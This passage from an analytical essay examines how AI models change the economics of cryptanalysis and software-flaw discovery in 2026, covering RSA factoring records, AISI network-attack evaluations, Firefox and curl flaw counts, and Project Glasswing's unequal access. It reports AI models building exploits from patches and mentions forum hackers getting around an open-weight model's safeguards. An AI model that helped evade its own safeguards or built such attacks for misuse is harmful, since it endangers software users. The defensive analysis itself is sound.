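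Attackers can also find more efficient ways to compute a key. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that two people working with AI coding agents broke the public record for factoring RSA numbers twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition raised it from 829 bits, where it had stood since 2020, to 862, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic raised it to 896. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such results, attributes the records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics.

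According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis's run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of 30 graphics processors for a year. Weis used idle machines, but renting them at an assumed $2 an hour would cost about $500,000. By the usual formula, a 1,024-bit key is about 30 times harder to break, which raises the cost to some $16 million. Most criminals could not afford that, but a government or a large company could, and Weis considers such keys vulnerable to many organizations with large fleets of processors. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a 2,048-bit key, the common size today, is 35 billion times harder to break than the 896-bit record. A million processors would need about a million years to break one.

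Google DeepMind's findings of November 2026 also concern 1,024-bit keys. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures and factor keys with less computation, but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, says that computation fell by a factor of 3.5 and that one forgery still takes four billion queries. Adding about 50 bits to a key would cancel that saving. The factoring method may matter more to small owners because it reduces the computation needed to break many keys together, so a key that isn't worth attacking alone could be broken along with thousands of others.

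Sometimes a new method saves far more than this. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported an attack that halves the effective key length of HAWK, a signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST was considering for use against future quantum computers. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the work needed to break the smallest test version fell from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, and the AI model worked on it for about 60 hours. The designers withdrew the scheme, which nobody was relying on yet.

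### The weaknesses of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA, the US codebreaking agency, and two other government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed further discoveries, this time affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The next day, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cited experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms.

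Outsiders have had to guess which encryption is affected. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded from what the NSA tells operators to replace that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Valsorda considers RSA and a longer 384-bit curve adequate for the time being, but Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, advises people to assume that RSA is affected too. On March 15, 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificates from issuers that use one of the 256-bit curves, but Ferris (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI confirm weaknesses in internet crypto*, cautions that nobody has established a link between this change and the weaknesses.

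Bitcoin's signatures also use a 256-bit curve, but a different one. Bitcoin's price fell about 15% in a day, according to bloomingbit's *Bitcoin Security Alliance Urges US to Share AI Cryptanalysis Findings* (2026), and an industry group backed by BlackRock and Coinbase asked to see the findings. An owner with a sound key is safe without matching the leading AI companies' computing power. But relative power still matters, as the group's request shows, because those companies may learn that a key is unsound years before its owner does.

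### Replacing what has weakened

Longer keys are enough when the attacker's work still grows steeply with key length, as it does for factoring on ordinary computers. They help much less against a large quantum computer, for which the work grows slowly. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* reports that the estimated number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, needed to break 2,048-bit RSA fell from a billion in 2012 to 20 million in 2019, and then by another factor of 20. Owners need new algorithms to protect against such machines, and NIST has already published post-quantum standards based on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI say the new weaknesses do not affect these standards. Anyone can use them, so small owners benefit from research that others paid for, as they do with widely used software.

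Adoption is slower than invention. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching several years from now but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Organizations with old equipment will probably take longer, and the NSA still allows 2,048-bit RSA on legacy systems. Soghoian (2026) warns in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that a rushed change can take important systems down.

Bitcoin owners can't switch by themselves, because the network has to accept the new kind of signature first. In the *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (2026), a group of Bitcoin developers promised proposals by the end of January 2027 but left adoption to Bitcoin's users. Even after the network accepts the new signatures, owners will have to move their coins to new keys, and those who have lost their old keys can't. For encrypted files, switching keys may already be too late, because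 someone who copied a file years ago can keep it until the old key becomes easy to break.

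## Firefox, curl and the price of finding software flaws with AI

AI companies charge for each token, or fragment of text, that a model processes while searching for software flaws. If more tokens always turned up more flaws, software security would resemble Bitcoin mining, and a richer attacker could outspend a minority owner. But if the flaws eventually run out, the owner only needs someone to finish the search.

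### A simulated attack on a network

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview ten attempts at taking over a simulated company network, each limited to 100 million tokens. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that the model completed the attack in three attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the token limit.

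According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview did better, finishing the same attack in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, focused on industrial systems, which it finished in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first attack in three of ten.

The usual price of $12,500 per attempt comes from Breunig's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, not from AISI. At that price, a completed takeover cost about $42,000 with the first version of the model and would cost about $21,000 with the newer one. A human expert charging $200 an hour would do the job for $4,000. But Breunig's figure may be too high. It comes to $125 per million tokens, while runs of up to 50 million tokens in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* cost about $10 on average and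 always less than $60, though they used older models on smaller tasks.

Extra tokens help an attacker less and less. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. It illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. At that rate, a little over 5 points per doubling, an attacker with 100 times a rival's budget would gain about 36 points. That advantage is real but much smaller than the same budget would give in Bitcoin mining.

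A larger budget per run can also make each success more expensive. AISI found that the cost per success falls at first, because very short runs almost never succeed, and later rises, because the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. In the illustration, if every run used its whole budget, a success would take 40 million tokens at the small budget and 167 million at the large one. A profit-seeking attacker would often do better with many short attempts, except in long attacks, which need a minimum number of tokens per attempt. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the 32 steps with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

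All of these attacks targeted networks that nobody was defending. The model started with access to the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* mentions a related point from skeptics that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release led to no catastrophe.

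### More tokens or a better model

Breunig concluded from AISI's first results that defenders must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. In this view, the outcome depends on spending, not cleverness. Breunig does see a limit to attackers' spending, because it depends on the market value of a successful exploit. Breunig also warns that widely used open-source software is a more valuable target, which partly offsets the benefit of sharing the cost of finding its flaws.

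Breunig's conclusion is about finding flaws in code, but AISI measured attacks on a network. The attack ends at step 32, and a model getting further through it with more tokens doesn't show that programs contain an endless supply of undiscovered flaws. The owner of a network can also protect it without outspending anyone on tokens, by installing updates, controlling who has access and keeping good logs, as AISI recommends.

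Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who writes as antirez, objected to the comparison with mining for a different reason. He argues that enough guesses will eventually solve a mining puzzle, but that running the same model on the same code eventually stops turning up anything new, because the model's intelligence limits what it can find. His example is a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD caused by several mistakes in combination. The weak models he tried reported some of the mistakes but did not work out how they combined. Somewhat stronger models are less likely to report anything, he says, because they produce fewer false reports but still can't find the real problem. This is an informal test on a single flaw, but the mechanism is plausible.

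Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model can be applied here by giving each AI model its own number of flaws it can find. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the best available AI model can find 60 of them. Breunig is right while the defender is still working through the 60. Once the defender has found them all, an attacker with the same AI model gets nothing, however much it spends. If a new AI model then comes out that can find 80, the additional 20 flaws are open to whoever uses it first.

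According to AISI, raising the best models' budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the tasks they can reliably complete from about 2 hours of expert work to about 14. AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length was doubling every 4.7 months at a fixed budget. At that pace, using 20 times as many tokens gives roughly the same gain as 13 months of progress in models. An attacker who is a year behind could thus nearly make up the gap by spending more on tokens, at least on tasks that a weaker model can do at all. Sanfilippo argues that weaker models cannot find some flaws, however many tokens they use.

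### Firefox

Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security flaws a month in its Firefox browser in 2025. The monthly count then rose from 25 in January 2026 to 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April, according to a chart in Willison (2026), *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. An early version of the AI model Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws fixed in April. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) lists 180 of those 271 as "high severity", meaning that visiting a malicious page could be enough for an attack.

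Mozilla had already searched Firefox with the weaker Opus 4.6, which led to 22 security fixes. Mozilla attributes the jump from 22 to 271 both to better models and to improvements in its own methods of steering them and filtering their output, so the jump is weaker support for Sanfilippo than it appears.

Mozilla concludes in *The zero-days are numbered* that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can win decisively. Until now, an attacker could spend months of expensive human effort finding one flaw that automated tools had missed. If a model can find everything a human expert can, attackers lose this advantage. Mozilla says it has found no category of flaw that humans can find and Mythos Preview can't. It has also seen no flaw that a top human researcher could not have found, and it doesn't expect future models to find new kinds that humans can't understand, because people designed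 Firefox in modules they could reason about.

Any fixed version of the program surely has a finite number of flaws. It is harder to know whether defenders are close to finding them all, because a list of what Mythos Preview found doesn't show what it missed. A lasting fall in the number of fixes would be better evidence, but Mozilla has changed how it counts. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* explains that the advisory for Firefox 150, the release with the 271 fixes, had only 41 entries because some covered many flaws. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) announced in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each flaw it finds internally. They also warn that such counts are not a reliable measure of security, because companies don't have to register flaws they discover themselves.

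Subject to that warning, the later numbers are still high. Firefox 159, released on October 27, fixed 167 registered flaws, 108 of them high-severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). That is well below April's 423 but nearly eight times the 2025 monthly average. Mozilla has also been releasing new versions more often since September. The numbers did not return to normal in the half year after Mozilla wrote that it had turned the corner.

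A stronger model also found more flaws in code that Mozilla had already searched. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated the 81 flaws as high severity. Mythos Preview had found 180 in April. The lower number could mean that Firefox is running out of flaws, but OpenAI may also have searched less, and some of the code had changed in the meantime.

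### curl

curl is a free program for transferring data, with more than twenty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. A small team maintains its 176,000 lines of code, which people have been testing and auditing for years. By the time of the Mythos scan in May 2026, other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 corrections in eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more security flaws.

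The scan reported five security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, and his colleagues confirmed one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were documented behavior and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that Mythos Preview was not much better than the tools before it and that new flaws were slowly becoming harder to find. In June a security engineer spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI and listed 22 issues, and the team was treating one of them as a confirmed flaw, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

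The flaw counts from curl's releases contradict these two reviews, which suggest that curl was close to saturation. curl announces its flaws with each release, so the counts below are per release, not per month. The spring figure is the difference between published totals.

| curl release | Security fixes |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | 6 |
| Two releases in spring | 12 together |
| June 24 | 18, a record at the time |
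| Early September | 9 |
| October 14 | 22 |

The curl team accepted no reports of flaws in July, so it is fairer to combine the September and October releases than to read the lower September figure as a fall. Together they contain 31 fixes in 16 weeks, or about two a week, roughly the same rate as in the eight weeks before the June release. That is triple the rate for the January release, which had less than one fix a week.

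One of the flaws fixed in October was among curl's worst in years. OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic uses to search important open-source software, found it in September, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* and earlier posts. It was an error in how curl handles memory, and in rare circumstances a malicious server could use it to run its own code. The Mythos report in May had covered the same part of curl and found no memory errors. Unless curl's developers introduced the error after May, the Mythos scan missed it.

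In November the same service reported 45 more flaws. The team confirmed five, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. By then the team had raised its standard for what counts as a security flaw, so it would probably have confirmed more than five in May. Stenberg doesn't know which model the service runs, so it is impossible to tell whether a better model or a longer search made the difference, which is what Breunig and Sanfilippo disagree about.

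Stenberg expects the flood of reports to end, but can't say whether that will take six months or four years. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026* proposes watching for the end by tracking the median age of newly reported flaws, which will drop once researchers have found most of the old ones. In June the median was still over six years, and one flaw was more than 25 years old. This is a better test than a monthly count because it depends less on how many people are searching or how strictly the team judges their reports.

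### What could keep the race going

The median age also indicates that most of the flaws researchers were finding in curl in June did not come from AI-written code, since a six-year-old flaw predates today's AI coding tools. This may change, and AI-written code could add flaws as fast as defenders fix them. Mozilla warns in a footnote that if AI writes more of a program, the code may become too complex for people to understand, and that its flaws may then grow more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them.

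Suppose programmers add 5 flaws a month and defenders find 10% of the open flaws each month. The number of open flaws then settles at 50, where defenders find as many as programmers add. If AI triples the number of new flaws but raises the share that defenders find to 50%, the number of open flaws falls to 30. If the share stays at 10% because the new code is harder to understand, it grows to 150. Both outcomes seem possible. AI tools can also catch mistakes before they reach users, and curl already uses them to review proposed changes.

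Better models are almost certain to arrive. AISI's estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months was already faster than the 8 months it had estimated in November 2025, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the trend. Each new model could reopen programs that defenders had finished searching with the last one. The flaws that remain may also be more dangerous than their number suggests. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports on an analysis that Google published in September. It found that flaws discovered by AI are more likely to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. (The low-severity reports in curl's November scan are a clear exception.)

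Attackers also use AI to find software flaws. In Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, says that for every zero-day his group can trace to AI, there are probably many more. Google caught an attacker planning to use an AI-assisted exploit on a wide scale, and believes it may have prevented the attack.

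Fixing flaws is a more immediate problem than finding them. Curl got its scans for free, and the limit was the time of a few maintainers. Breunig had expected money to be the only limit on the search for flaws, since a model can keep looking until the budget runs out. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg as saying that in May the maintainers were receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Of the 45 reports in November, 41 pointed to real problems, and 11 of those were still waiting for a fix when Stenberg wrote about them. The AI had suggested patches for several, but most of those patches needed more human work.

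The maintainers have had to protect themselves from the number of reports. Besides the July pause, they have handled all but the most serious reports in public since October 26, so that more people can help. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the less serious flaws. Companies that depend on curl could have bought support contracts, which remained valid during the pause, but no new customers signed up.

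Mozilla has a larger staff and could tell it to put other work aside. But a published fix protects only the users who install it. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports signs that the AI model GLM 5.3 can use Firefox patches to work out attacks on older versions. Automated repair would reduce the work for both projects, and Google already uses an AI agent called CodeMender to fix flaws. DeSouza (2026) of Google predicts in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that code will eventually be harder to exploit than ever, after a risky period in which attackers can use the same models on software that hasn't been fixed yet.

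More computing power may also help attackers in ways it doesn't help defenders. AISI found that extra tokens are most useful where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. They help little where feedback is weak or missing, and on a set of medical questions every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. An attacker usually learns quickly whether an attempt has worked, but someone investigating a break-in has to reconstruct what happened from incomplete records, often with no way to confirm the answer. AISI did not test such investigations, so it is only a guess that extra tokens would help them less. Defenders get feedback as good as the attacker's when they find and fix flaws in their own code, which is a reason to spend on that first.

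### What could end it

Memory-safe programming languages such as Rust rule out most memory errors, a very common source of serious flaws. Of the 81 flaws in curl that the team had confirmed in 2026 by November, Stenberg attributes only 14 to mistakes that such a language would most likely have avoided. This count understates the benefit, though, because the severe flaw in the October release was probably one of the 14.

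AI has made it much cheaper to rewrite software in another programming language. In November someone used AI agents to rewrite curl in Rust for $8,600, in a little over three weeks. Stenberg is not impressed, because the copy lacks over 200 corrections his team made to the original in those weeks, and a new version needs years of use before anyone can trust it. The Rust version also has 340,000 lines of code, where the original had 185,000. Mozilla uses Rust for parts of Firefox, but says it can't stop everything else to rewrite decades of older code. Cheap AI translation might change that if the translations turn out to be reliable.

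A formal proof would go further. It is a computer-checkable demonstration that a program meets its specification for every possible input. This would be saturation in the strict sense, because an attacker using any number of tokens, or a better model, would find no flaw that the specification rules out.

But somebody has to write the specification, and some of curl's flaws come from uncertainty about what it should say. The June release fixed at least three problems with web addresses that have an extra dot after the host name. For one of them, in which the dot followed a numerical address, Stenberg decided that curl should ignore the dot. A user argued that curl should report an error instead, and Stenberg considers the matter unsettled. A proof could show that curl follows either rule, but not which rule is safe for the programs that rely on curl. Someone would also have to keep the proof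 current through about 11 changes to curl a day.

Isolating components from each other can protect software even when its code has flaws. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a separate process with few privileges, so an attacker normally needs one flaw in the code that displays pages and another in the sandbox. When Mozilla used an AI system to try to attack Firefox, these layers blocked many of the attempts. Isolation also leaves defenders with less code to search completely. If the display code has 50 open flaws and the sandbox has 4, an attacker has 200 pairs to choose from, but fixing the 4 sandbox flaws removes every pair.

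This is probably the most affordable way for a minority owner to reach saturation, because the owner can concentrate on the small amount of code that separates the valuable parts of a system from everything else. That code has to be sound, however, and Firefox's still isn't. The high-severity flaws that Mozilla fixed in October included several ways to escape the sandbox.

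## Project Glasswing: what unequal access to the best model changed

In the spring of 2026, most software makers could not buy access at any price to Mythos Preview, the model that found 271 flaws in Firefox, because Anthropic chose who could use it. On April 7, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to twelve launch partners, including itself, for defensive work. The others were Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received it, and many partners had already been using it for several weeks. IBM joined in May. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced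 that about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries would get access, including some in power, water and healthcare.

Chinese and Russian firms could not join at any stage because Anthropic's terms bar companies controlled from either country. Independent researchers, who look for vulnerabilities in other companies' software and often earn a bounty for each valid report, could use only public models.

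Unequal access to Mythos Preview lets us study capability share separately from spending. Capability share is an actor's AI capability relative to the strongest actor's, and it depends on both computing power and model quality. A rich actor can usually buy more of both, but Huawei could not have obtained Mythos Preview no matter how much it spent on tokens. If only spending mattered, Huawei could have kept up by running weaker models for longer.

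The separation isn't perfect, because Anthropic also gave participants up to $100 million of free use. That averages up to about $2 million for each of the roughly 50 initial organizations, a negligible amount for Apple or Huawei. But free use and publicity may have made firms search harder for flaws. Epoch AI suspects that greater interest in finding flaws explains part of the 2026 rise in disclosures.

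The evidence that Mythos Preview was better than other models is stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks, it scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model. But the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, says it is "just not true" that it finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, the partners' results came more from effort than from the quality of the model.

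### What the firms with access found

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, uses the public record of software flaws to measure the effect of access. The data cover all 176,384 flaws that entered the main international catalog between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 that appear only in China's national database. Mosk mainly compares 13 firms with access (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after. The comparison is of changes in each group's monthly disclosures, so it doesn't matter that Google always disclosed more than a Chinese router maker. The method assumes that disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing.

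The firms with access increased their disclosures by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or 36 more flaws a month for a firm that had averaged 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which can do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%. Disclosures rose about as much for flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, as for those that a test can. The increase therefore extended beyond the memory errors that AI finds most easily.

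Several checks support these results. The effect disappears when Mosk treats the launch as if it had happened a year earlier. The increase is still about 100% after allowing for a separate trend among the firms with access. The median time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were probably not just clearing a backlog.

The increase is much smaller when members are compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms that were not members at the launch. Relative to these firms, members' disclosures rose by about 40%, and the statistical evidence is weaker. This comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have gained access in June, and the gain over Chinese firms was also smaller in those early months. But the 26 firms could also use good American models that were closed to the Chinese firms, and Epoch AI's *Data on cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) notes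 that OpenAI started its own program for trusted partners on May 7. So the 40% is probably closer to what the best model added in its first two months for a firm that already had good ones.

The average firm with access went from publishing about 4 internally found flaws a month to 32, which is the most direct evidence that the model helped. But that increase accounts for only about a third of the rise in published flaws. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, although independent researchers didn't have the model. Some of these outsiders may have worked for other Glasswing firms, because Mosk counts a flaw as internal only if the affected firm's own people found it. Others probably used public models. Either way, the total rise overstates what a firm gained from its own access.

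### Fewer attacks per flaw, but not fewer attacks

Every published flaw gives attackers information, so doubling disclosures could have led to more attacks. Mosk checked for this in two catalogs of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The table shows how much the share of exploited flaws changed at the firms with access, in percentage points, with the share before the launch in brackets.

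| Flaws that attackers exploited | Relative to Chinese firms | Relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Within a month of publication | −0.9 (from 1.4%) | −0.6 (from 1.6%), not significant |
| Within three months | −0.8 (from 1.7%), not significant | −1.2 (from 1.9%) |
| Already by the day of publication | −0.8 (from 1.2%) | −0.9 (from 1.4%) |

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall even if they exploit as many flaws as before. The 13 firms had been disclosing about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7%, within three months. If disclosures rise by two thirds and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 1.0%. Mosk finds that roughly this happened. The number of exploited flaws did not change significantly, though the data are too sparse to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

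Glasswing may still have prevented attacks that would have come later. A standard scoring system rated the added flaws as likely to attract attackers as earlier ones, and attackers can no longer use them against anyone who has installed the fixes. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the exploits they used between April and September, so any benefit would take longer to appear. However, the number of flaws with publicly available attack code rose by about two thirds, in line with the rise in disclosures.

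### What happened to the excluded firms

Mosk's results show that the excluded firms disclosed far fewer additional flaws than the firms with access, but not that the excluded firms became less safe. The number of flaws a firm discloses is weak evidence of how many remain, because a firm that discloses few may have good code or may not have looked for them.

Chinese firms also disclose under different rules. Since 2021 they have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. Mosk finds no sign that China tightened these rules around the launch, and Chinese firms published more of their own flaws afterwards, so the rules probably don't explain the gap. But attacks on Chinese products take much longer to come to light. The first evidence appears a median of 175 days after a flaw is published, compared with the same day for the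 firms with access. A study that ends six months after the launch would therefore miss many attacks on Chinese products.

Attackers didn't have Mythos Preview during those months either. An undiscovered flaw in a Huawei router does little harm while attackers have no tool that can find it. Excluded firms are in danger if attackers obtain a comparable model before the flaws are fixed.

The excluded firms got some help from independent researchers. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers and found that, after the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, compared with researchers who had never worked on it. They stayed in the market and reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese firms' code. They also reported more in Chinese firms' code, but that estimate is uncertain because few researchers work on that code.

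Although the shift spreads part of the benefit to firms without the model, it is small. The 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code had each been finding one flaw every four years elsewhere. Multiplying that rate by two and a half adds roughly 30 flaws a month worldwide, in a catalog that gains about 5,000 a month. Part of the decline in Glasswing code may also continue a drift that began in 2025.

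### One patch for the bank and the hospital

Owners of widely used software don't need the best model if its developers can use it. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a small hospital gets the same update as JPMorganChase, and the hospital's update doesn't make the bank's any less effective. If the bank finds a flaw in Linux and the maintainers fix it, the fix also reaches Linux users in Shanghai, whose own software makers can't use Mythos Preview.

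This makes much of software defense a common good. The update would work just as well if the hospital's share of the world's wealth fell a thousandfold. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices. The flaw could have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website, and the maintainers have fixed it for everyone who uses the library.

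Few people have enough reason to pay for common goods such as open-source software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), the company had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers by May 22, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. On November 2, Anthropic said it had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities, of which 629 (12%) had been fixed. Some of the reports may be false alarms, since Anthropic sent most of them without an independent check, but the backlog is still large.

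Companies that sell software seem to have coped better. Mosk finds that firms with access to the model fixed flaws reported by outsiders as quickly as before, even though disclosures doubled. That result covers only flaws with a published fix, though. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, most of them still undisclosed. Anthropic originally committed up to $100 million of free use for finding flaws, but only $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. In June it said it would shift its support toward fixing flaws and getting the fixes installed.

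### Patches that arrive late or never

Many organizations get less from this common good than they could. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone describe "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and are slow to update. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

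Neglecting security may have made sense for these firms. An attack used to need skilled people at many steps. There were far fewer of these people than vulnerable companies, and some of the people feared arrest. A small firm could be easy to break into and still not be worth an attacker's time. Murphy and Stone argue that AI removes this protection by making each additional attack cheaper. They expect many firms to invest more in security only after suffering serious damage.

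The cost of turning a published fix into an attack has already fallen. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave Mythos Preview 21 fixes for the core of Windows, without the source code. It produced eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organization's devices and forces a restart on day 11. The model would have finished all eight before the first of those devices received the update. Even a business that requires updates to be installed within two weeks is therefore exposed for days.

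An attack also needs targets, a way in and a way to avoid detection, as Xiao and colleagues point out, so it costs more than the $2,000 for the exploit. But an attacker who uses the same exploit on 1,000 organizations spends only $2 per organization on it. This is bad for small owners who relied on being unprofitable to rob. In the profit test from the opening section, the cost of robbing them falls while their wealth stays the same.

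Attackers may not need to wait for the fix. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found a way to exploit a flaw from a rough idea of it, well before the public patch. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a rumor could undermine the usual practice of keeping a flaw secret while a few people prepare the fix. The more organizations share in the work, the more likely a rumor is to get out. According to a reader's comment on the post, the same developer complained that small maintainers lack access to the best models and asked Project Glasswing for help.

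Old equipment is harder to protect. A hospital can update its office computers overnight, but medical devices and industrial control systems often run software that only the manufacturer can change or that can be updated only at fixed times. Each new fix puts such equipment at risk, because it reveals a flaw that will stay open for months or forever. Glasswing could therefore make a hospital's scanners less safe even as it protects the office computers. Mosk can't settle this, because the data don't show whether users installed the fixes.

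Fixes to shared software don't protect custom code, such as a billing program that a hospital wrote for itself. The hospital's one advantage over an outside attacker is that it has the source code, which a public model can search for vulnerabilities. The hospital can also add protections that don't depend on any particular patch, such as two-factor authentication and good logs.

### The months before attackers catch up

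Early access is useful only until attackers have a comparable model. They are most likely to get one as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two such models with closed ones and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February on short hacking tasks and a closed model from November 2025 on simulated network attacks. The seven-month figure, which comes from the simulated attacks, is less certain because it rests on fewer tests.

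Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards nine days after its release.

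A lag of four to seven months from April 7 would have given attackers a model as capable as Mythos Preview between early August and early November. AISI warned against this kind of extrapolation, because nobody knew whether open-weight models would match so large a jump. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on August 14, came fairly close. It was announced with a score of 54.4 on ExploitBench, just below Mythos Preview's 57.2, although Epoch AI's broader index places it further behind. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built attacks from Firefox fixes that users had not yet received, and each attack cost about $1,000.

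Suppose a new model can find 100 old flaws in each firm's software, and a firm that uses the model fixes a fifth of its remaining flaws every month. A firm with six months of early access has 26 flaws left when attackers get a comparable model, and a firm with four months has 41. A firm without early access still has all 100 and has to start searching at the same time as the attackers. It could eventually catch up, but each new model released on the same terms would put it behind again.

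The lag may be shorter for defense than for attack. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, however, Mythos 5 was far ahead with 78.0. If these scores carry over to unknown flaws, Chinese firms had a good tool for checking their own code about four months after Glasswing launched. Z.ai has listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it also gave selected security partners early access and held back the public release for two weeks. In the example above, two weeks of early access would leave about 89 of the 100 flaws.

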